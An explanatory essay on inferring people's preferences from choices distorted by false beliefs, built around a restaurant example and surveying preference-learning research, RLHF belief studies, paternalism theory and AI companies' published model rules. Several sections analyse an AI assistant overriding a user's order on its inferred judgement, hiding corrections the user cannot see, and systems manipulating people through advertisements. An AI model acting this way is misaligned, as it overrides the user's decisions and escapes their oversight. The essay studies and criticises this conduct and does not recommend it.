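| With frogs' legs | The kitchen is bad | Salmon | Steak |
| Without | The kitchen is good | Steak | Salmon |

One such order is nearly enough to tell the two apart. Suppose the learner thinks a new customer is equally likely to be like Carl or like Hugo, and tells the customer that the kitchen is bad. If he still orders steak from the long menu, the chance that he is like Hugo rises to about 99%. If he switches to salmon, the chance that he is like Carl rises to about 95%.

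### What behaviour alone cannot settle

This test assumes that criticism of the cook doesn't change what either man enjoys. Perhaps Carl is like Hugo, except that he stops enjoying steak with strange menus whenever somebody has just criticised the cook. That would be a bizarre taste, but it fits everything he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each outcome to that person, and a planner, which includes the person's false beliefs and biases and turns a reward function into behaviour. They assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, which makes its task easier than it would ever be in practice. In Carl's case, the learner would know what he would order after hearing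 about the cook.

Even then, the learner cannot rule out any reward function. For each one, there is a planner that produces exactly the observed behaviour by ignoring the reward function and always behaving that way. The learner also has no safe option, because whatever it does, there are possible tastes under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

Scientists faced with too many explanations usually prefer the simplest, but that doesn't help here. Here are four accounts of Carl, all of which fit his behaviour, and what an assistant that believed each one would bring him from a bad kitchen after he had seen the frogs' legs and asked for steak:

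| What Carl wants | How he chooses | What the assistant brings |
|---|---|---|
| A good dinner | He picks the dish he expects to be best | Salmon |
| A bad dinner | He picks the dish he expects to want least | Ruined steak |
| To order exactly what he orders | He does what he wants | Ruined steak |
| Nothing in particular | He orders out of habit | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Each account must contain enough information to reproduce Carl's orders, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the orders. The last two accounts are that program plus a few instructions, so they are about as simple as an account can be. The account on which he wants a bad dinner is the sensible one with two minus signs added, one for his tastes and one for his way of choosing.

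The sensible account is probably longer than the last two, because it has to specify how much each bias affects each choice. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would need to include the size of both effects. This part of the case is an argument, not a proof. The results about simplicity also assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short to write. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

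A learner therefore has to start with assumptions about what people want or how they choose that it can't learn by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must make them too, because the theorem also applies to people, yet they often agree about when a friend is making a mistake. But people disagreed when psychologists asked them which answers to the Allais paradox were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

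The theorem is less alarming for someone building an assistant than it sounds. The builder can easily assume that people generally want good dinners, which rules out the account on which Carl wants a bad one. The hard cases are those like Carl and Hugo, where both accounts make sense.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of this kind from poker. Alice has a strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one particular pair of cards. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that he is unlikely to hold the pair. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he does hold it. Observers could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, which is like telling the diner about the cook. They could also look at how she reaches her decision. If Alice were a computer program,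 one version of her would calculate from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But observers would need to know what each part of the program stands for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

The confusion can do more harm when the learner also controls what people see. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the resulting purchases that people like the products. Similarly, a shopping assistant might find that a woman buys the $279 breadmaker whenever a luxury model is beside it. If it infers that the luxury model makes her enjoy the cheaper one more, it has a reason to show her luxury breadmakers every time, but if it infers that the luxury model misleads her, it has a reason to stop.

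### Assumptions that separate beliefs from tastes

In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a plausible assumption makes it possible to infer from a gambler's bets both his mistaken belief about a fair coin and his attitude to risk.

Suppose that after three heads in a row, the gambler will have $100 however the next flip lands. He is just willing to give up $1.50 if it lands heads in return for an extra $1 if it lands tails. Since he starts from $100 either way, an extra dollar should be worth about the same to him after heads as after tails. He must therefore think tails is one and a half times as likely as heads, which gives tails a probability of 60%. Larger bets then show his attitude to risk. If he dislikes risk, he will demand better terms as the gap grows between what he would have after heads and after tails. The analyst can now keep this attitude to risk and replace his 60% with 50%. If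 he dislikes risk, his informed choice is not to bet.

The analyst has to assume that the gambler cares about money equally whichever side comes up. Another man might know that the coin is fair but enjoy each dollar one and a half times as much when he wins it on tails after a run of heads. Like Hugo, he would be making no mistake, yet he would place the same bets as the gambler, at small stakes and large. Few people would believe that such a man exists, which is why the inference is convincing for money. It is easier to believe that somebody enjoys steak more in an unusual restaurant. In another paper, which Bernheim and Rangel cite, Kőszegi and Rabin themselves argue that choices alone cannot identify preferences.

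Bets could also separate the two diners. If Hugo thinks frogs' legs on the menu are no evidence about the kitchen, he will pay the same for a bet that the kitchen is good whichever menu he sees. Carl will pay much more for that bet after seeing frogs' legs.

The program that Evans and colleagues built for their toy town makes more assumptions and tries to infer more. It describes a walker by five things: how much the walker likes each restaurant, the walker's beliefs about which are open, how strongly nearby pleasures tempt the walker, whether the walker foresees this temptation, and how random the walker's choices are. It assigns equal probability to a range of values for each, then uses Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities based on the walker's route.

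In the case of the closed noodle shop, the long route suggests that the walker loves noodles if they were nearly sure the shop was open. If the walker knew it was closed, the route is no evidence either way about noodles. Without more evidence, the program keeps both possibilities open, and an assistant probably should too.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. They showed 40 people the long route and 31 people a route in which the walker passed one donut store and stopped at a second, and asked them to explain what they saw. For both routes, the three kinds of explanation that people gave most often were the three that the program rated highest. People and the program both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose donuts on two trips, but take the long way round to the vegetarian café on a third.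 A learner that counted visits would infer that the walker preferred donuts. The program gave a 59% chance that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought the walker did.

This agreement is good evidence that the program uses roughly the same assumptions as people. It doesn't show that either was right, because the walkers were drawings with no preferences to check. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

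Their model also has a place for inference from a menu. Its simulated people revise their beliefs when they observe something, and the menu could be one of the things they observe. But the learner would need to know how much a diner reads into frogs' legs, as two descriptions of Carl show:

| | Value of a good steak | Chance of a good kitchen, long menu | Chance of a good kitchen, short menu |
|---|---|---|---|
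| First description | 10 | 80% | 23% |
| Second description | 16 | 50% | 14% |

Steak is worth 8 on average with the long menu and 2.3 with the short one under both descriptions, so Carl's orders fit both. If the assistant estimates from its own evidence that the chance of a good kitchen is 40%, steak is worth 4 under the first description and 6.4 under the second. The assistant should then order salmon if the first description is right and steak if the second is. It could therefore order the wrong dish even after correctly deciding that Carl is responding to a belief. The price he would pay for a ticket on the kitchen would again show which description is right.

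### Judging what happened as well as what people chose

Carl orders before he knows how his steak will turn out. If the learner could also observe him sending the steak back, it would have much more evidence about his tastes.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use information of this kind. They study a common way of training AI systems, in which a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid. The first clip ends with the robot at the left edge, and the second ends with it elsewhere. Someone who thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will pick the first clip. If the robot can't do this, and the learner assumes the person knows it can't, the learner will conclude that the person wants the robot at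 the left edge for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip this score:

rewards during the clip + V(where the clip ends)

V is the person's estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The learner looks for rewards and estimates that together explain the person's choices, then keeps only the rewards. When two clips end in the same place, V is the same for both and cancels out, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards.

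They prove that this recovers the person's goals under two conditions. First, the person's preferences between whole futures must depend on rewards that add up step by step. Second, the person must judge every clip by imagining how it would continue, always with the same beliefs about how the robot acts and how the world works. Those beliefs must imply that where a clip ends makes no difference to how things go in the very long run.

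To test the method, they simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the shared goal from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 choices to bring its typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the best square scored 1 and the worst 0. That is a lot to ask of a real person, but they had made the task deliberately hard by never letting the two clips end in the same square. The learner needed fewer choices when the clips could end in the same square.

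In the restaurant example, the equivalent would be to ask each diner to compare a whole evening that ended with a ruined steak to one that ended with salmon. Carl would prefer the salmon and Hugo the steak. If the descriptions stopped when the waiter took the order, their answers would also depend on what they expected from the kitchen.

Carl doesn't quite meet the second condition, because he changes his view of the kitchen when he sees the menu. A person watching clips of a robot could similarly learn how it behaves. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to allow for this. They also assume that the clips show everything the person cares about, so the method could go wrong if a clip showed a good-looking steak but not that it was raw inside.

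### What people believe about the AI they are training

People who compare clips also have beliefs about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for this kind of training.) Someone who prefers the long road may like gentle drives, or may want to arrive quickly but doubt that the car can stay on the cliff road. If engineers later improved the car, someone who had only doubted it would want the short road, but a learner that had recorded a taste for gentle drives would keep taking the long one.

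Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The people who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed detectably from the people who had seen no video. Each group had 46 people, and the researchers counted only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. So the study shows that beliefs about a machine can affect these choices, but it is weak evidence about how much they usually do.

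They also worked out what a wrong belief can cost. In a simplified setting, if a person misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system's total reward falls by at most

δ ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the misjudgement.

In a simulation, a trainer's accurate beliefs about a robot usually helped, but not always. When the robot moved at random half of the time, it scored an average of −7.4 if its trainer knew this and −8.5 if its trainer thought it never moved at random. But when it moved at random only a tenth of the time, it scored 1.5 if its trainer knew this and 3.1 if its trainer thought it never moved at random.

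Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about a system's known limitations, or showing them typical examples of its current behaviour, before asking them to choose. Informing people first means the learner doesn't have to separate their beliefs from their preferences afterwards. The examples must be typical, because a company could otherwise get the answers it wanted by hiding its system's crashes.

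### People who are still learning

A person's beliefs may also become more accurate with experience, in which case the learner could wait. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. A service that treated the early choices as settled preferences would recommend the wrong films.

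They show that what an observer can learn depends on how the person learns. Suppose first that the observer knows only that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice, but can't discover how much the person likes anything else. If a man orders steak every night, the observer can't tell whether he hates every other dish or likes them all equally, and so won't know what to bring him if the steak runs out.

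The observer can learn more about somebody whose estimates of the options become accurate but who still chooses a little at random. Under the exponential formula, how often such a person picks the worse options shows how much worse they are. For example, with the noise setting at 1, someone who settles into ordering steak 73% of the time and salmon 27% values steak about 1 more than salmon. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error in these estimates shrinks on average as choices accumulate, once the person has tried every option. The early mistakes stay in the record but matter less and less. The observer has to know the noise setting, though, and the person's estimates must approach the truth. Waiting won't help if Carl never orders steak from a short menu and so never tests his belief about those kitchens.

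More data also won't correct a learner whose model of the situation is wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that can't see everything relevant and has to estimate the rest with an imperfect model. They put an upper limit on the error in the preferences it learns. Part of this limit shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another part comes from the imperfect model and stays until the model improves. Similarly, an assistant that overestimates how much Carl infers from seeing frogs' legs on the menu could misjudge his taste for steak however many of his orders it sees.

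### Conclusions that need less than the belief

Bernheim and Rangel would rather discard a choice based on a misunderstanding than reinterpret it as a choice among the options the person thought they had. In 2008 they suspected that economics, neuroscience and psychology could rarely identify those options, though they said it might be possible in some cases, citing Kőszegi and Rabin.

Discarding mistaken choices is a sensible precaution for somebody studying old sales records. It is less necessary for an assistant that can ask Carl what he infers from seeing frogs' legs on the menu, provided his answer is accurate. If a person is usually mistaken, discarding those choices may also leave few to learn from.

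An analyst can sometimes identify a misunderstanding while assuming almost nothing about a person's tastes. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people two gambles, one of which was at least as good as the other whatever happened. All 88 people who saw descriptions that made this obvious chose the better gamble. When the descriptions combined some outcomes and hid the comparison, 58% of another 124 people chose the worse one. Anyone who grants that people prefer more money to less can conclude that most of the second group misunderstood the gambles, even without knowing what they thought they were choosing.

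Most choices involve a trade-off, so neither option is better in every way. Caplin and Martin show that an analyst can still sometimes tell which of two presentations leads to better decisions. In their example, employees choose between a cheap health plan and an expensive one. The cheap plan is always better value, but about half of the time the expensive plan gives better access to doctors. The percentages show how many people choose the cheap plan:

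| Presentation | When access to doctors is the same | When the expensive plan has better access |
|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 80% | 20% |
| Plain language | 90% | 70% |

A regulator who thought the cheap plan was always the right choice would prefer plain language. But under the usual wording, most people switch to the expensive plan when it offers better access to doctors, which suggests that they care about access. Plain language seems to have made them less likely to notice the difference in access.

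If we take the choices people made under the usual wording, then switch a random 63% of those who chose the expensive plan to the cheap one and a random 3% of those who chose the cheap plan to the expensive one, we get the plain-language row of the table. Random switching can't make anybody's choice better informed, so the usual wording must be at least as good for any tastes that fit the data. Caplin and Martin find that an analyst could rank the two presentations in two-thirds of the possible sets of results for a choice like this, counting only results that fit some consistent set of tastes.

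Jean-Michel Benkert and Nick Netzer (2018) also ask when an analyst can find the best way to present a choice, given a theory of how each presentation distorts what people choose. They show that people's choices under different presentations are enough for some theories and never enough for others. For example, a diner might read down the menu and order the first dish he finds acceptable. By changing the order of the dishes, an observer could learn which ones he finds acceptable, but would never learn which of those he likes best, and so couldn't tell which dish to put at the top.

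An assistant could use Caplin and Martin's method to decide where the wholesaler's note should go on the menu. It would compare what diners order when the note is at the top with what they order when it is at the bottom, and see which orders correspond more closely to the kitchen's real quality. It wouldn't need to find out what any diner believed. But the method assumes that a presentation affects only what people know, not what they want. That assumption seems safe for the position of a note but not for the frogs' legs themselves, because a customer like Hugo wants steak more when they are on the menu.

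## When correcting an inferred belief becomes paternalism

Suppose a man orders steak, and the assistant, fairly sure that he is like Carl, who trusts the frogs' legs, brings him salmon instead. Many people would call that paternalism, which usually means interfering with someone's choice for their own good and without their consent.

Paternalism about ends replaces a person's goal with one that someone else thinks is better. The assistant would do this if it brought the diner a salad on the grounds that he should care more about his health. Paternalism about means accepts the person's goal but changes how they pursue it, as when a passenger corrects the address in the satnav without telling the driver.

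Paternalism about ends fits most naturally with what Bernheim and Taubinsky call objective theories of well-being, which hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Standard welfare economics assumes instead that each person is the best judge of their own well-being. An assistant that overrides Carl can accept most of that assumption, because it replaces only his belief about the kitchen and not his view that a good dinner is better than a bad one.

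Defenders of overriding an inferred belief can say that it is at most paternalism about means. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a well-known example that supports them. A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize him without really infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But Mill added that if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn the man and let him decide whether to cross.

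Mill's distinction matters in the restaurant too. If the cook is certain to ruin the steak, Carl has no reason to order it. But if the assistant thinks there is a 45% chance of a good steak, then with the usual numbers steak is worth 4.5 to him and salmon 5, so the assistant would order salmon. If a good steak were worth 12 to him instead of 10, steak would be worth 5.4 and the assistant would be wrong. In a case this close, the assistant's choice depends on both its knowledge of the kitchen and its estimate of how much Carl likes steak. If that estimate is slightly off, the assistant overrides what Carl wants while believing it has only corrected his belief about the kitchen.

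### Better off, "as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein say that their nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Someone who defends overriding Carl could appeal to the same standard, since Carl would probably agree after one bite of the steak that he should have had salmon.

Sugden objected in a 2017 article on nudges towards healthy living that the standard leaves open which of a person's judgements counts. A woman may order cake and also say she wishes she ate less of it. A planner who treats the wish as her real judgement and the order as a lapse has chosen between the two for her. If she has made no judgement, the planner has to imagine what she would think with full information and self-control, so the judgement is partly the planner's own.

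Sunstein replied in 2018 by separating three kinds of case. In the first, people already have a clear preference and a nudge helps them satisfy it, as a satnav helps a driver. In the second, they admit to a problem with self-control and the nudge helps them overcome it. In the third, they would be content with either of two outcomes, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. Sunstein accepts that the standard gives no single answer in the third kind of case, but maintains that the first two are common.

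This is a good reply for Carl, who clearly prefers a good dinner to a bad one. It is less helpful to an assistant that has only inferred his belief. Carl and Hugo place the same orders from the same menus, so a learner that sees nothing else cannot tell them apart. It must keep its starting odds, which the developer chose, directly or through training.

With the values used earlier, overriding the order does better than leaving it alone if there is less than a 62.5% chance that the diner simply likes his steak in such places. One developer might start its assistant at 50% and another at 70%. With the same orders and the same bad kitchen, the first assistant brings salmon and the second brings steak. Both developers could say they were serving the diner's informed wishes, but the dinners differ only because the developers chose different starting probabilities.

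This can happen even if both developers are honest. Someone who can't stand overcooked steak will find it hard to believe in Hugo, and may never think to assign him much probability.

### How people choose for others

People who restrict others' choices often seem to favour their own ideals. In an experiment for *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) asked some participants to act as "choice architects", who decided which options other participants, the choosers, would have. The options were payments on different dates, so a chooser might have to decide between, say, $10 soon and $15 later. An architect who disapproved of impatience could remove the $10.

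Architects frequently did remove the impatient options, even when they could have given advice instead. They believed that this benefited the choosers.

*Projective Paternalism* (2019), an earlier version of the study, describes three possible motives for an architect. She might act like a well-informed planner who applies the usual standards of behavioural economics. She might remove options she wishes she could resist herself, assuming that others share her weakness (mistakes-projective paternalism). Or she might try to align other people's choices with her own aspirations (ideals-projective paternalism).

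The architects' own ideals, rather than the usual standards, best explained what they did. Economists often treat the pull of *immediate* money as a bias. If even the earliest payment is some weeks away, a chooser who prefers the smaller, earlier one shows no sign of that bias, and a conventional planner would let her have it. The architects removed impatient options in these cases too. They also didn't mainly remove the options they had trouble resisting themselves. Their choices in the laboratory predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

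The architects in the study sincerely thought they were helping, so an AI developer's confidence that users will be better off is weak evidence that they will be. The developer's ideals could enter the AI through the habits that a training team labels as mistakes, or through the corrections that its raters reward as helpful. The developer could then impose those ideals on millions of people at once, far more than the few strangers an architect in the experiment could affect.

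The comparison has limits, though. An assistant may know far more about its user than the architects knew about the choosers, and the experiment doesn't show how often AI developers behave like the architects. The experiment also concerned patience, which many people regard as a virtue. A developer should be most suspicious of corrections involving saving, drinking and exercise, because many people have ideals about these, while few have ideals about salmon and steak.

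One way to look for projected ideals is to count how many corrections go in each direction. On our invented numbers, someone who knew the kitchen would switch the diner from steak to salmon on 6% of his visits and from salmon to steak on 16%. An assistant that only moved him to salmon would ignore most of his mistakes. If it did the same for everyone, somebody involved in building it probably thought people should eat more fish. This test can't prove much by itself, since real mistakes can also go mostly in one direction, as they did in the compound-interest experiment.

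### Four ways a correction can go wrong

Even a developer with no ideals to impose could build an assistant that treats Hugo like Carl and denies him a steak he would have enjoyed. The best safeguard is to require evidence of the diner's belief besides his order, such as a remark about the kitchen or what he ordered on another evening after hearing about the cook. However, Carl will keep getting bad steaks until the assistant has that evidence.

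The assistant's belief may also be false. For example, a rival restaurant may have posted fake complaints about the cook. The diners who trusted the menu would then have been right, but all those who used the assistant would miss a good steak on the same evening. People's own mistakes are usually more scattered, because they don't all rely on the same source.

A developer could guard against such errors by allowing an override only when the assistant is, say, 95% sure of the relevant fact. But if the assistant is 80% sure the kitchen is bad, and rightly so, Carl would be 3 better off on average with salmon, and the rule would prevent the override. That loss may be acceptable for a dinner, but it wouldn't be if Carl were ordering a medicine and the assistant was 80% sure he was allergic to it. In that case, though, the assistant should stop and tell him.

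Some beliefs matter to people as more than estimates of what is true. A woman with hay fever sees a homeopathic remedy next to the antihistamines in a pharmacy and assumes it works because a pharmacist stocks it. Her neighbour buys the same remedy because she grew up with homeopathy and distrusts ordinary medicine. Both want to stop sneezing and both are wrong about the remedy, so swapping it for antihistamines would be paternalism about means in either case. But the first woman would probably be glad to learn the truth, while her neighbour would feel that someone had overruled part of how she lives.

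An assistant could therefore refuse to act against people's convictions and only tell them what it knows. The neighbour will then keep sneezing, and someone with the same outlook and a serious illness could die. People can also defend a careless guess as a conviction when challenged. The assistant can ask what would change the person's mind, although this is an odd question to ask someone buying hay fever pills. Someone who answers "a good study" is treating the belief as an estimate.

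A person may also never find out that the assistant changed anything. The diner will at least notice that he was served fish instead of steak. But if a shopping assistant decides that a luxury breadmaker is a decoy and leaves it out of the search results, the shopper can't object because she doesn't know it was left out. The assistant may then take her silence for approval and do it more often.

If well-being consisted only of how people feel, a hidden correction that left them content would do no harm. Bernheim and Taubinsky find that view of well-being unsatisfactory because it "applauds happy delusions". Most people would want to know about the correction, and the assistant can easily tell them what it changed and why. But it has to tell them before the choice is final so that they can change it back, and someone who receives forty such notices a day will soon stop reading them.

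### When a planner doesn't know which choices to trust

These safeguards are mostly meant to reduce the assistant's uncertainty before it acts. The assistant could also choose an action that does reasonably well whichever explanation is right. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, work out how a benevolent planner would do this.

Naik and Reck assume that a person has one set of preferences that ought to guide the planner, and that the person's choices reveal it in at least one frame, which they call the normative frame. The planner knows what the person would choose in every frame but not which frame is normative. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no answer when the person's choices differ between frames, and Naik and Reck want to supply one.

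Their simplest method treats the frames like different people whose interests the planner has to balance. Let *ψ(θ)* be the probability that frame *θ* is the normative one, and *u(x, θ)* the value of *x* according to the person's choices in that frame. The planner picks the option with the largest

Σ_θ ψ(θ) × u(x, θ)

Suppose the assistant can't reach the diner tonight and has heard worrying things about the cook. It knows that the diner would value this steak at 8 from the menu alone, and at 0 if he had heard a warning. The warning might give him an accurate idea of the steak, or its tone might put him off a steak he would have enjoyed. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the warning would only put him off. If it would, the menu-only frame is the normative one.

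| | Steak | Salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Value with the menu only | 8 | 5 |
| Value after a warning | 0 | 5 |
| Average, with a 70% chance that the menu-only frame is right | 5.6 | 5 |
| Average of the square roots | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Lowest average, if that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 80% | 4 | 5 |

A planner who cares only about the average serves steak. But a planner may think it worse to risk a dinner worth nothing than to miss one worth 8, which Naik and Reck call paternalistic risk aversion. One way to represent this is to take square roots before averaging. The gap between 0 and 5 then counts for more than the gap between 5 and 8, so this planner serves salmon.

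The last row is for a planner who has only a range of probabilities that seems plausible for each frame. Following a standard theory of choice under ambiguity, this planner judges each option by its lowest average across that range, and again serves salmon. Both cautious planners favour salmon because its value is the same under both frames. More generally, when two policies have the same average, a planner averse to this uncertainty will choose the one whose value depends less on which frame is right.

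The same reasoning applies to defaults, such as the pension contribution an employer sets for staff who don't choose one. An extreme default, which almost nobody would want, pushes people to choose for themselves. That can be attractive if their reluctance to change a default is just a bias. But if opting out is a real burden, an extreme default imposes it on nearly everyone. Naik and Reck show that the safer default is the one a person would choose if opting out were no trouble. Similarly, an assistant filling in an online food order could select the dish the diner would probably pick, instead of selecting one he is unlikely to want so that he looks at the menu.

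This method protects people from bad outcomes without protecting their right to decide. In the table, both cautious planners override the diner even though his order is more likely than not to be the right guide. If the frames had agreed about the steak and disagreed about the salmon, the same caution would have favoured leaving his order alone. So a developer can't treat the method as a substitute for the diner's consent.

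It can also fail when the frames agree. If the diner overlooks the wholesaler's note wherever it appears on the menu, he will order steak every time, and the planner will conclude that steak is better for him. Naik and Reck exclude most cases of limited attention by assumption. They also acknowledge that comparing values across frames is as hard as comparing them across people. The 8 and the 5 in the table have to be on the same scale, and a person's choices within each frame don't guarantee this.

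### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that bear on overriding a user. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

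Under the constitution, Claude should consider a person's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and the final goals behind their request. It should also respect the person's right to make decisions about their own life, and care about their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". In one example, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

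This suggests that Claude should tell the diner about the cook, then order the steak if he still wants it. In another of the constitution's examples, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, though it need not fix them, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work. The diner likewise presumably wants the whole dinner to be good, which supports telling him about the cook even if he hasn't asked.

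The Model Spec is more explicit about paternalism. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, and can raise that information with them, for example by pointing out that they could regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The choice Carl would make if he were informed is such a prediction.

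KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of the Spec on what a model learns from memories and earlier conversations. Under this section, a model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. When a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly, it should state its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays someone's bills automatically should check with them before paying a company whose bank details have changed. If users ask how the model used what it knows about them, it should answer fully and accurately, but the shopper who never saw the luxury breadmaker wouldn't know to ask.

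OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 18 update had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October text on relevant information suggests what to do in the restaurant example, where the false premise is that the kitchen is good.

Both companies would generally have an assistant inform the diner and then do as he asks. They differ more in how they reach that answer. Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, so it asks Claude to weigh the diner's autonomy against his other interests. OpenAI ranks explicit instructions above inferred preferences, which makes its models' behaviour easier to predict but less adaptable to unusual cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

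The menu case is hard when the diner can't answer. OpenAI's ranking forbids acting on an inferred *preference* against his instruction, but an assistant that orders him salmon would say it had kept his preferences and corrected a belief. The warning about predicted decisions weakens that excuse, so the steak seems closer to what OpenAI intends. The constitution asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what a person wants, but "a steak" and "a good dinner" are both plausible.

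Neither company's rules settle what to do if the diner just asks for something he would like. Ranking instructions above inferences doesn't help, because he hasn't given an instruction about the dish. The assistant has to rely on his past orders, which may fit both Carl and Hugo.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that if it trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It can avoid some of this by having models follow instructions, but when a model learns from people's choices, someone at the company still has to decide which choices the model will treat as mistakes.

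The hardest case is when the assistant belongs to the business that wrote the menu. A kitchenware shop might build its assistant on Claude and stock a luxury breadmaker mainly to help sell its $279 model. Under its constitution, Claude should respect the shop's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, and the shopper's right to make her own choices. OpenAI similarly lets developers direct how an application works within OpenAI's limits, and lets users direct the model within the developer's. A shopper who says the $279 model must be the sensible one because it is in the middle of the range has drawn the conclusion the shop hoped for. If the assistant knows why the shop stocks the luxury model, it has to decide whether telling her would be ordinary honesty or interfere with a product decision the shop is entitled to make.
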